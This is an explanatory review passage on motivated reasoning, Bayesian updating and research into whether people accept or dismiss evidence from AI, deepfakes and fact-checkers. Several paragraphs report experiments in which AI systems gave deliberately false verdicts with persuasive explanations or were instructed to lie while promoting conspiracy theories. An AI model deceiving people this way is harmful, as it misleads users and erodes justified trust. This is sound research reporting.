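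The same researchers' *Bayesian or biased?* measured how close people's beliefs were to a Bayesian benchmark after they received new political information. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking generally ended up closer to the benchmark. This is evidence against Kahan's view that better reasoners are more prone to political bias, and it is consistent with the mixed results on reasoning ability in the newer European quiz.

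In *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2025) gives a formal argument that makes the problem look even harder. He argues that people who believe something because they want to can respond to new information in exactly the same way as people who believe it because of earlier evidence.

Suppose two people hear a report that supports a claim with a likelihood ratio of 9. The first has good grounds for giving the claim even odds. The second has grounds only for odds of 1 to 4, but wants the claim to be true and so overestimates those odds by a factor of 4. Both therefore start at 50%, and both reach 90% if they update correctly. An equally strong report against the claim would have moved both to 10%. An observer can't tell from their responses to evidence which of them is the wishful thinker, because the wish affected only the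 prior.

People's wishes can also affect what they believe about a source. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little models someone who wants to think well of a politician and therefore adjusts related beliefs, such as how accurate or biased the newspapers covering the politician are. Someone might rate a critical newspaper poorly because its reporting surprised them, as in the source model, or because they want to protect the politician. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the motive itself, as Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, or find a situation in which priors cannot matter.

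### An experiment in which a Bayesian would learn nothing

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment of the second kind, reported in *The Fake News Effect* (2022). It puts every participant in the position of the reader in the third row of the table, who starts at 50% and should not change how much they trust the source.

Participants first guessed the answer to a factual question. In one question, they learned that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to guess the rate in 2016. Their answer had to be a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus, so they had a reason to be honest.

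Participants then see a message telling them that the true answer is greater than their guess, or that it is less. The message comes either from "True News", which is always right, or from "Fake News", which is always wrong. They do not know which, and must estimate the probability that it came from True News.

Someone who has just said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess should expect both True News and Fake News to say "greater" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so neither message is evidence about which source sent it. This holds for a Republican who guessed 80 and a Democrat who guessed 40, because each message refers to that person's own guess.

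A person who wants crime to have risen under Obama may still find "greater" more believable than "less". Thaler describes this with an extra term in Bayes' rule, written here in logarithms, where *T* and *F* stand for True News and Fake News and *x* is the message:

$$\log\frac{P(T\mid x)}{P(F\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}+\log\frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(x\mid F)}+\varphi\,[m(T,x)-m(F,x)]$$

The first two terms on the right are ordinary updating. In the third, *m* measures how much the person would like the message to be true or false, and *φ* measures how strongly such wishes affect their judgment. For a perfect Bayesian, *φ* is zero. The design makes the middle term zero as well, so a person's trust in the source should depend on the direction of the message only if wishes matter. People who are generally slow to update give the middle term too little weight, but this makes no difference here because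 the term is zero.

Thaler analysed nearly 8,000 judgments on political topics by 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought messages that favoured their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that did not. The difference appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between trust in favourable and unfavourable political messages. A replication a year later, with the analysis specified in advance, confirmed the results.

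The size of the effect is easier to judge as a likelihood ratio. Average trust was about 57%, so a gap of 9.1 points means roughly 62% for a favourable message and 53% for an unfavourable one, and the odds differ by a factor of about 1.45. In the source model, a report from a source with 80% reliability has a likelihood ratio of 9. People's wishes affected their judgment when they had no information at all, but a moderately good source would easily outweigh an effect of that size.

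Thaler considered several other explanations, including that participants were cheering for their party instead of giving their real opinions. If so, their first guesses would already have been partisan, and they would have had no reason to shift further after the message. But when Thaler asked half of the participants for a second guess, they were more likely to follow messages that favoured their party. Participants might also have made hasty first guesses that were less partisan than their real beliefs, then corrected them after more thought. Thaler cannot fully exclude this, though participants spent almost the same time on favourable messages (14.6 seconds) as on unfavourable ones (14.8 seconds).

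The similar times also suggest that motivated skepticism does not require a long search for faults. Participants doubted the unfavourable messages even though they had no method or data to examine.

A further result makes selective disbelief harder to defend by appealing to priors. On political topics, participants trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. True News always pointed from the participant's guess towards the right answer, while Fake News always pointed further away from it. Many participants had apparently guessed wrong in the direction they preferred, then put more trust in messages that pushed them further that way. This pattern did not appear on neutral topics. How much a person's trust favoured one party's messages also accounted for 13% of the variation in initial political beliefs, compared with 7% for age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics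 of the person's state combined. Some priors may therefore result from earlier wishful thinking.

### Wishes that matter when people argue

Thaler's messages came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, unlike most real information. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) wanted a test that would work with ordinary political arguments, so they used the fact that a Bayesian should reach the same belief from the same information, whatever order it arrives in.

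Their first study asked people about real ballot propositions. Participants learned which party's politicians tended to support a proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, the party information should have more influence when it comes first.

It did not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. Although this sharper test found no motive, the same participants showed the usual signs of bias. They found reasons more persuasive when they agreed with their earlier opinion or their party's position, and an endorsement from their own party affected their vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. Little and Nunnari point out that all of this is reasonable for someone who sincerely believes that their party usually supports better policies.

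The second study used no party labels. The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition, and told them their side either before or after they read four pieces of information about it. Those who learned their side afterwards were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Both groups read the same information, so the larger difference is good evidence that the assigned side affected how people interpreted it. Beliefs measured during the reading suggest that this effect accounts for about half of the increase, although Little and Nunnari planned that analysis only after seeing the data.

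The second study assigned people a goal at random, so differences in their prior beliefs can't explain its result. It also suggests that people preparing to defend a position may be more prone to motivated skepticism than people who only have to judge the evidence, even if the judges have strong political loyalties.

The Bayesian explanation also cannot fully account for Kunda's caffeine experiment and Dawson and colleagues' card puzzle, because both used topics on which participants had little prior opinion. The large body of evidence from political ratings, including the 1979 experiment and many of the studies that Ditto and colleagues combined, is much weaker against that explanation. It establishes selective disbelief but gives little indication of how much of it comes from wishes.

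Reactions to welcome evidence can help separate the explanations. Thinking more highly of a welcome source can be consistent with Bayes' rule, since the reader who started at 90% also came to trust the source more. People break the rule when they can see that the evidence is weak but still change their beliefs a lot because of it, which justified doubt about surprising claims could not explain. Jettinghoff (2025), in the University of British Columbia dissertation *Believe What You Will*, argues that motivated reasoning has support in the ordinary standards by which people decide what they ought to believe.

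*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) includes the relation between motives and prior beliefs in its review of open questions. The best reading of the current evidence is that prior beliefs explain much of the gap in ratings, and that wishes have a smaller, separate effect that grows when people have a side to defend.

### Counting a prior twice

Even a person with no preference about which conclusion is true can misuse a well-founded prior. The most common way is to count it twice, first when judging how good the evidence is and again when updating on it.

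The reader who started at 10% shows how this happens. After hearing the surprising report, the reader correctly lowers their estimate of the source's reliability from 80% to 44%. The reader then reasons that a source with 44% reliability deserves little weight. The formula gives such a source a likelihood ratio of 2.6, and applying this to the original odds of 1 to 9 gives a probability of 22% instead of the correct 50%.

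The reader has counted the same surprise twice, though each step sounds sensible. The reader downgraded the source only because the claim had a low prior, and the starting odds already included that prior. Finding a mistake in the source's calculations would have been a separate reason to give the report less weight.

Kahan discusses this error on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. If people weigh new evidence only by whether it fits their priors, no valid evidence will ever change their minds. If they also use sound independent criteria, they will eventually reach more accurate beliefs, but more slowly than they should.

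To estimate the delay with the source model, suppose a second, independent source with the same 80% reliability confirms the surprising claim. A reader who updates correctly goes from 10% to 50% after the first report and to 90% after the second, while one who counts the prior twice each time reaches only 22% and then 57%. The same error has little effect on readers who already agree. A reader who starts at 90% ends up at 99.3% after one report instead of 98.8%.

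The doubtful reader can legitimately carry a lower opinion of the source over to an unrelated subject. Suppose the source now makes a claim that both the doubtful and the sympathetic reader consider 50% likely. The doubtful reader, who trusts the source 44%, should move to 72%, and the sympathetic reader, who trusts it 88%, should move to 94%. They now disagree about a subject on which they had agreed, though neither made a mistake in updating. But if the doubtful reader was wrong about the first claim, that error has also affected their judgment of the second.

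Asking people about both the claim and its source can expose double counting. In this model a reliable source is always right, so anyone who thinks there is a 44% chance the source is reliable must give its claim a probability of at least 44%. The reader who ends up at 22% contradicts their own rating of the source. An experimenter could detect this without knowing the reader's prior, what the reader wanted to be true, or whether the claim was correct.

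## The view that people accept from AI what they reject from people

People often dismiss unwelcome evidence by objecting to its source. A Republican can discount a Democrat's crime figures because the Democrat wants voters to believe them. An AI system belongs to no party and has no obvious stake in the argument. If people resist evidence because of its source, they might accept from an AI what they would reject from a human opponent.

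Some extra doubt about an opponent is reasonable. In the previous section's model, a source that was 80% reliable and otherwise answered at random raised a reader's confidence in a claim from 10% to 50%. Suppose the source is instead a partisan who, when unreliable, always answers "yes" because the party wants that answer. The partisan is certain to answer "yes" if the claim is true and has a 20% chance of doing so if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 5, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 36%. A reader who thinks an AI makes mistakes in no particular direction should therefore update more on its report than on the partisan's.

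*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) sets out a psychological version of the argument before testing it. Most language models seem neither Democrat nor Republican, so they may lack the partisan cues that provoke motivated skepticism. A private chat with a machine also spares people the embarrassment of admitting doubt to another person.

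### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had failed because they did not answer the particular evidence each believer had in mind. Many psychologists had held instead that facts would do little because believers want the theories to be true, for example for the sense of control they give.

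Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, condensed this into a short statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it below 50 did not continue. In the treatment group, the AI then tried to refute each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. The control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The researchers told all participants they were talking to an AI.

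In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. About 27% of treated participants fell below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. In a second experiment, the difference between groups was 12.3 points. Participants in the first experiment rated their theory again after ten days and after two months, and their belief had not significantly recovered. Belief fell by about 5.8 points even among people who gave their theory the highest rating for personal importance.

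The researchers later found errors in the data behind these figures, and in 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original article. They still find a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The main finding therefore looks sound, though the exact effect sizes may change a little.

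The finding is consistent with believers wanting to believe. In Kunda's account, people can give up a conclusion they like when they cannot find a way to dismiss the evidence against it. An AI that answers each of a person's reasons leaves fewer ways to dismiss the evidence than a standard leaflet would.

### Telling people that the AI is a human expert

Everyone in the 2024 experiments knew that they were talking to an AI, so either the facts or their source could have changed people's minds. To separate these explanations, Boissin and colleagues recruited 506 people who believed a conspiracy theory and 449 who held some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Each had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were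 talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a human-like style.

Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. When Boissin and colleagues compared statistical models, the data favoured the one with no label or style effects by a factor of about 518,000. This is less decisive than it sounds because the factor covers six possible effects, and would be about 9 per effect if they contributed equally.

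The same model argued against the belief in every group. If people had been more open because they thought they were talking to a machine, calling it a human expert should have made them more defensive and reduced the effect. It did not, which suggests that the effect came mostly from the facts and arguments.

Some participants may not have believed the label. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group described their partner in clearly human terms and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The expert group also had a higher dropout rate (47.5%, against 42.7% in the AI group), but the groups still did not differ when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

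A more serious limitation is that Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with an unnamed expert of no stated party, so their experiment cannot show whether a Republican would accept from an AI what they would reject from a Democrat.

Other experiments also suggest that people respond to the content. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), participants discussed false political beliefs with GPT-4o, which they believed was a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. The human-expert label increased belief change, but the ChatGPT label did not. Overall, 29% of participants switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one, but the conversations did not reduce certainty in Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

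Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Conversations with an AI lowered their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect did. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its arguments to the person's information or to their values. *Just the Facts* compared eight versions of the conspiracy conversations with 1,297 people, and the effect also persisted under most of the changes.

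### Fact-checks credited to AI, experts and crowds

Experiments on fact-checks come closer to testing the partisan part of the argument. In one by Myojung Chung and colleagues, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, 645 Americans read a social media post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, then a correction credited to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI. People generally found a correction less credible when it cleared the other party of a false charge. This partisan gap was significantly smaller when the correction came from an AI or a crowd, but it remained when the correction came from experts, whether or not they worked with an AI.

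The crowd result counts against the idea that people are less skeptical because no human is involved, since a crowd is made up of people with political affiliations and opinions. Readers may instead be reacting to whether they can imagine a single author with an agenda. That would also explain why adding an AI to the experts did not remove the gap.

Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023) found in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* that AI labels reduced motivated reasoning about fact-checks on COVID-19. In an experiment described by the University of Florida, readers showed less partisan bias towards a fact-check that cited an AI than towards one that cited human scientists. The experiment used false stories that blamed politicians for misdeeds such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste.

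Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, show how much the gap shrank and why. They recruited 477 people and analysed the 394 who had an opinion on gender-neutral language in Germany, a divisive topic there. Each person read a short human-written article for or against such language, credited to either a journalist or a news algorithm, and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was on a seven-point scale.

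Wischnewski and Krämer's regression estimates imply that readers rated agreeable articles about 1.4 points higher than disagreeable ones when they thought a journalist had written them, but only about 0.7 points higher when they thought an algorithm had. The gap was smaller because readers trusted agreeable articles less when they thought an algorithm had written them. They rated disagreeable articles about the same either way.

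Participants with no opinion on the topic rated the articles about as highly as those who disagreed with the articles, while those who agreed rated them higher. The bias in this experiment was therefore mostly too much trust in articles that participants agreed with. The AI label reduced some of that excess trust, but it did not lead anyone to accept what they would have rejected from a person.

A smaller partisan gap is therefore weak support for the view unless researchers also show that ratings of *unwelcome* evidence rose. The University of Florida's account suggests this may have happened with its fact-checks, because participants were more likely to find the AI version objective, balanced and trustworthy even when it refuted a negative story. AI labels may work differently on a correction, which readers may expect to be neutral, than on an opinionated article.

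A party label may not be much of an obstacle to correcting people's beliefs. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports an experiment with 216 people in which even fact-checkers with a known political stance reduced belief in misinformation, without a backfire effect.

Selective disbelief also persists when the fact-checker is an AI. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed people a false claim that falling gun ownership had cut violent crime in Kentucky, then a correction from an automated fact-checker. They told the 1,072 participants in their main experiment that the system was either 67% or 97% accurate. People who favoured gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim. Each extra point of support on a seven-point scale raised belief after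 the correction, measured from −3 to 3, by 0.43 points at 67% accuracy and 0.28 points at 97%.

Part of that difference is justified under Bayes' rule, because evidence from a more accurate source should shift a prior belief more. The experiment had no human fact-checker for comparison, so it does not show whether people resisted the AI less than they would have resisted a person. It does show that people can judge a source unevenly even when it is described as an AI.

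### The same openness to false evidence

If people respond mainly to the content of what an AI tells them, false content that looks like evidence can persuade them too. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the remaining 0.8% as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, tested how people respond to false content from an AI. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some participants also saw an explanation. In one explanation, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, supported a false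 headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a nationwide bus tour by Planned Parenthood.

A wrong AI verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these errors by a further 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones. Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking did not clearly protect people. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were somewhat more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing, so participants paid some attention to the argument.

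Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. Many people rate headlines roughly correctly to begin with, so an honest AI often tells them what they already think and gives them little reason to change their ratings. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that lies make better arguments. No group saw the same explanations credited to a person, so the experiment cannot show that people are more gullible towards AI than towards other people.

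*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that even an AI meant to be accurate did some harm. The AI correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. When the AI mislabelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less.

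*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of true and false persuasion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It substantially changed average belief in both directions, and was not consistently more persuasive when arguing against the theory. Participants also reported trusting AI more after it argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it.

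The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But these safeguards depend on the developer or whoever writes the instructions, and the participants themselves showed little sign of being harder to mislead than to inform.

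### Whether people still see AI as neutral

The original argument depends on people continuing to see AI as politically neutral. In 2023, Amaddio and colleagues found some political differences in how accurate people expected an automated fact-checker to be, in a smaller experiment with 302 Americans. Before seeing any correction, participants expected it to be right about 70% of the time on average. Conservatives and opponents of gun control expected lower accuracy, with a difference of about 10 percentage points between the two ends of the scale.

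In the main experiment, however, participants with liberal views rated the system as less reliable, having just seen it refute a claim that supported gun control. Their view of the system seems to have depended more on its latest verdict than on a fixed belief about its politics. Political views did not significantly predict whether participants called the system biased in either experiment, but the researchers had told everyone that a non-partisan group funded it. Without that reassurance, more people might have suspected bias.

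Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found a similar dependence on the verdict in three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about an AI that had detected an unusual pattern in someone's decisions. For example, a loan manager rejected more same-sex couples than average, or a judge ruled against polluting companies more often than average. Participants trusted the AI more, and were more willing to investigate the person, when the finding suited their politics. This held after Liu and Moore controlled for participants' general attitudes to AI.

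People may therefore see an AI as neutral at first, but as partisan as soon as it takes a side. Goel warns that AI messages could lose influence if particular groups stop trusting the technology, as has happened with human experts. The conspiracy conversations suggest that the loss might be limited among people who listen, since even participants with minimal trust in AI lowered their belief by a median of about 10 points. But those participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas in everyday life a person who thinks a chatbot favours the other side can choose not to ask it.

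## The view that AI origin gives people a new reason to dismiss evidence

AI systems make mistakes, and they can produce convincing photographs and recordings of things that never happened. Anyone who dislikes a piece of evidence can therefore object that an AI made it, or might have. People can raise this objection against almost any evidence, it is sometimes correct, and most people have no way to check it. It gives someone who asks, in Dawson and colleagues' terms, "Must I believe this?" a reason to answer no.

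People can dismiss evidence that openly comes from an AI, such as a chatbot's medical advice, because chatbots make things up. They can also dismiss authentic evidence, such as a video of a politician, by calling it a deepfake (a fake image or recording made with AI). And they can accuse the AI of taking sides. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

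### Selective distrust and general distrust

The view predicts an interaction between source and congruence, in which an AI label lowers ratings of unwelcome evidence more than ratings of welcome evidence. Someone who distrusts everything an AI produces would discount its evidence whether or not it was welcome.

Researchers can show people unlabelled photographs or recordings and ask whether an AI made them. If people answer yes more often for authentic photos that embarrass their own side, they are applying the suspicion selectively. That does not prove they are motivated to dismiss the evidence, since someone who honestly believes a politician would never make a certain remark has good reason to suspect a recording of it.

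### Politicians who call true stories fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by dismissing true evidence as fabricated. The tactic predates current AI. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister claimed that images of police violence in Catalonia were fake, and an American mayor called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes". Experts had confirmed the evidence in both cases.

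Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most participants read about the remark, and the others watched it on video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or made the false claim. Some versions of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

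Among people who had read about the scandal, the version of the claim about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the version blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

In an experiment run just after the 2022 elections, calling a video a deepfake mostly failed to help politicians. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, and that was when politicians blamed their opponents. The AI version of the excuse was therefore the weaker one, at least then. Video generators have since improved a great deal, so viewers now have better reason to believe such a claim.

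If people used the excuse selectively, it should mainly have helped politicians with their own supporters. Blaming opponents raised support more within the politician's party (0.28 standard deviations) than in the other party (0.17), but the difference was not significant among the more attentive participants. Supporters of the other party, who had a partisan reason to believe the scandal, also became less hostile. This looks more like general doubt than selective dismissal.

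It is also unclear how much claiming that a story is fake adds to a plain denial. In a separate experiment by Schiff and colleagues, the claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but its advantage over a plain denial (0.06) was not significant. A politician may therefore gain nearly as much by just denying the story.

The effect on belief depended on how the question was worded. In the last experiment, participants answered a direct question about whether the politician had really made the remark. Among those who saw no response, 44% believed the politician had, compared with about 35% of those who saw either claim of fakery. Earlier experiments used vaguer questions and found no clear change in belief, so some people may have become more supportive of the politician without becoming less sure that the remark was real.

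### Authentic photographs that people take for AI

*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* comes closer to a direct test, because no politician suggested that the images were AI-generated. Its 1,800 participants judged images drawn from a set of 40 that had circulated on social media. The set was evenly split between pro-Democratic and pro-Republican images, and between real photographs and AI images. Participants called 59% of the images AI-generated. They correctly identified 82% of the AI images but wrongly dismissed 36% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

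They often made this mistake with authentic photographs that conflicted with their partisan views. The view predicts this pattern, on top of a general tendency to suspect AI. Prior beliefs could explain part of the pattern, since Democrats and Republicans disagree about what each party's politicians are likely to do in front of a camera.

People can be highly suspicious of images in general, even those that matter little to them personally. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. When asked whether the image was AI-generated, yes or no, 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said yes, about the same as for the unlabelled AI image (46%). Crediting the agency lowered the figure only to 43%.

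Participants who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the publication's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for apparent AI use. But they asked about the image after participants had decided whether to sign up, so people who disliked the article may have been more likely to call its photograph fake, which would be a form of selective dismissal. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

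Outside experiments, people do not always object that evidence is AI-generated, even when it is. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on deepfakes about the war in Sudan. One post used a fabricated recording to accuse the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, of ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Commenters generally distrusted the posts, mostly because the story clashed with their politics, yet only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Some people accepted the recording as real but rejected the story told about it. These commenters were selective about what they believed, but they had many objections available that predate AI.

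### Labels on messages and advice

Labeling a message as AI-generated removes doubt about its origin, so researchers can test whether people hold AI origin itself against the content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

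The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about one point less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). The increase with the AI label was almost exactly the same as with no label. Most people believed the labels (94.6% of those who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human one), so disbelief does not explain the lack of a significant difference. Among older participants, the AI label did reduce persuasion by about three points compared with the human label.

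This is good evidence against a large general penalty for AI authorship, but much weaker evidence about selective dismissal. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, so few participants had a reason to look for an excuse to dismiss what they read.

*It Works When It Works*, which used political images, also found that AI labels helped people recognise where an image came from without changing how truthful they thought it was. A follow-up study tested how people judge unlabelled AI images after seeing labelled ones. The missing label made the images seem more authentic, but the earlier labels made people more skeptical, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

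Health advice allows a better test of selectivity, because people often have strong expectations about it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) told 1,502 American adults that some advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice either matched common sense or was accurate but surprising. For example, a person trying to lower their cholesterol heard either that they should eat less saturated fat or that full-fat dairy was fine if they ate fewer carbohydrates.

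On a five-point scale, participants gave the nurse's advice an average of 3.53 for credibility, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Surprising advice averaged 3.12 and unsurprising advice 3.46. This drop was not significantly larger when the advice came from an AI (*p* = 0.45), as it should have been if people used AI origin as an excuse to reject surprising advice. The result was the same when participants said whether the patient should follow the advice (*p* = 0.94). The experiment could have missed a small interaction, but there is no sign of a substantial one in the estimates.

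Surprising advice can also be welcome. In another scenario, a patient had chest discomfort, and the surprising advice was to treat it as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. This was the better news, yet participants penalised it for being surprising more than they did in the cholesterol scenario (0.48 points versus 0.20). Their doubt seems to have come more from their expectations, or from sensible caution about a possible heart attack, than from what they wanted the answer to be.

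In a third scenario, participants read advice about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, written with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Their voting preference did not significantly affect how credible they found each version, whoever gave the advice, so there was no partisan gap for an AI label to widen. Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were more skeptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as *more* competent, so AI origin gave them a reason to listen.

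### Scores that rate whether news is true

An AI can also rate other people's claims, and readers can accept or dismiss its ratings. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi paid 76 participants at Luiss University in Rome for correctly judging whether news items were true. Each person judged ten items in each of three phases. People wrote the false items in the first phase, and ChatGPT wrote them in the second without participants knowing. In the third phase, participants also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each item was true.

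Participants made more mistakes when their politics favoured the wrong answer. Manghi measured this pressure on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that someone with an extreme view saw a false story supporting it or a true story contradicting it. Each additional point raised the chance of a mistake by about 6 percentage points in the first phase and 15 in the third, a significant increase. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 82% to 80%.

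The AI's estimates did not remove the political bias, but this doesn't mean people dismissed them selectively. Participants made more mistakes when the estimate was close to 50%, and this pattern was no stronger when their politics favoured the wrong answer. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, with different stories in each. In the second phase, when participants had noticed no change in the task, the effect of politics had fallen to about 1 point. The choice of stories may therefore explain some of its later rise.

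*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Among 1,000 participants, AI credibility scores moderated partisan bias in judgments of political news and had more influence than likes and shares.

### Teaching people about generative AI

Teaching people what AI can fabricate might help them recognise fakes, or it might give them a reason to doubt everything. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi et al., 2025) tested this with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation, using a fake story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged four real news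 items and four AI-generated ones.

The disinformation video raised the odds that people would call an item fake by 16%. An item that people would otherwise have called fake half the time would be called fake about 54% of the time. The increase did not differ significantly between real and fake news, and people became no better at telling them apart. The art video's effect was slightly smaller and not significant. Tulin and colleagues did not examine whether participants' politics affected which items they doubted, so the result shows only general doubt.

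More specific instructions may work better. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) asked 212 people to rate how realistic and surprising each image was, and how well it supported its headline, before judging whether the headline was true. These participants believed false headlines slightly less than a separate group of 150 who had not rated the images (4.14 against 4.41 out of 10), and believed true headlines just as much. The headlines were not about politics or health, and the two groups came from separate experiments without random assignment between them.

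People can also doubt AI-written content according to its quality without being instructed to. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave 99 Polish students one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, and the other two made pseudoscientific claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". Students who more readily admitted that their views on health might be wrong gave the pseudoscientific conversations lower credibility ratings (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but not the accurate one (−0.04). With only 33 students per conversation, the differences between these correlations could be due to chance. Rządeczka and colleagues also did not vary the source or measure whether students welcomed the claims, so the study cannot show selective dismissal.

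### How much of the doubt is selective

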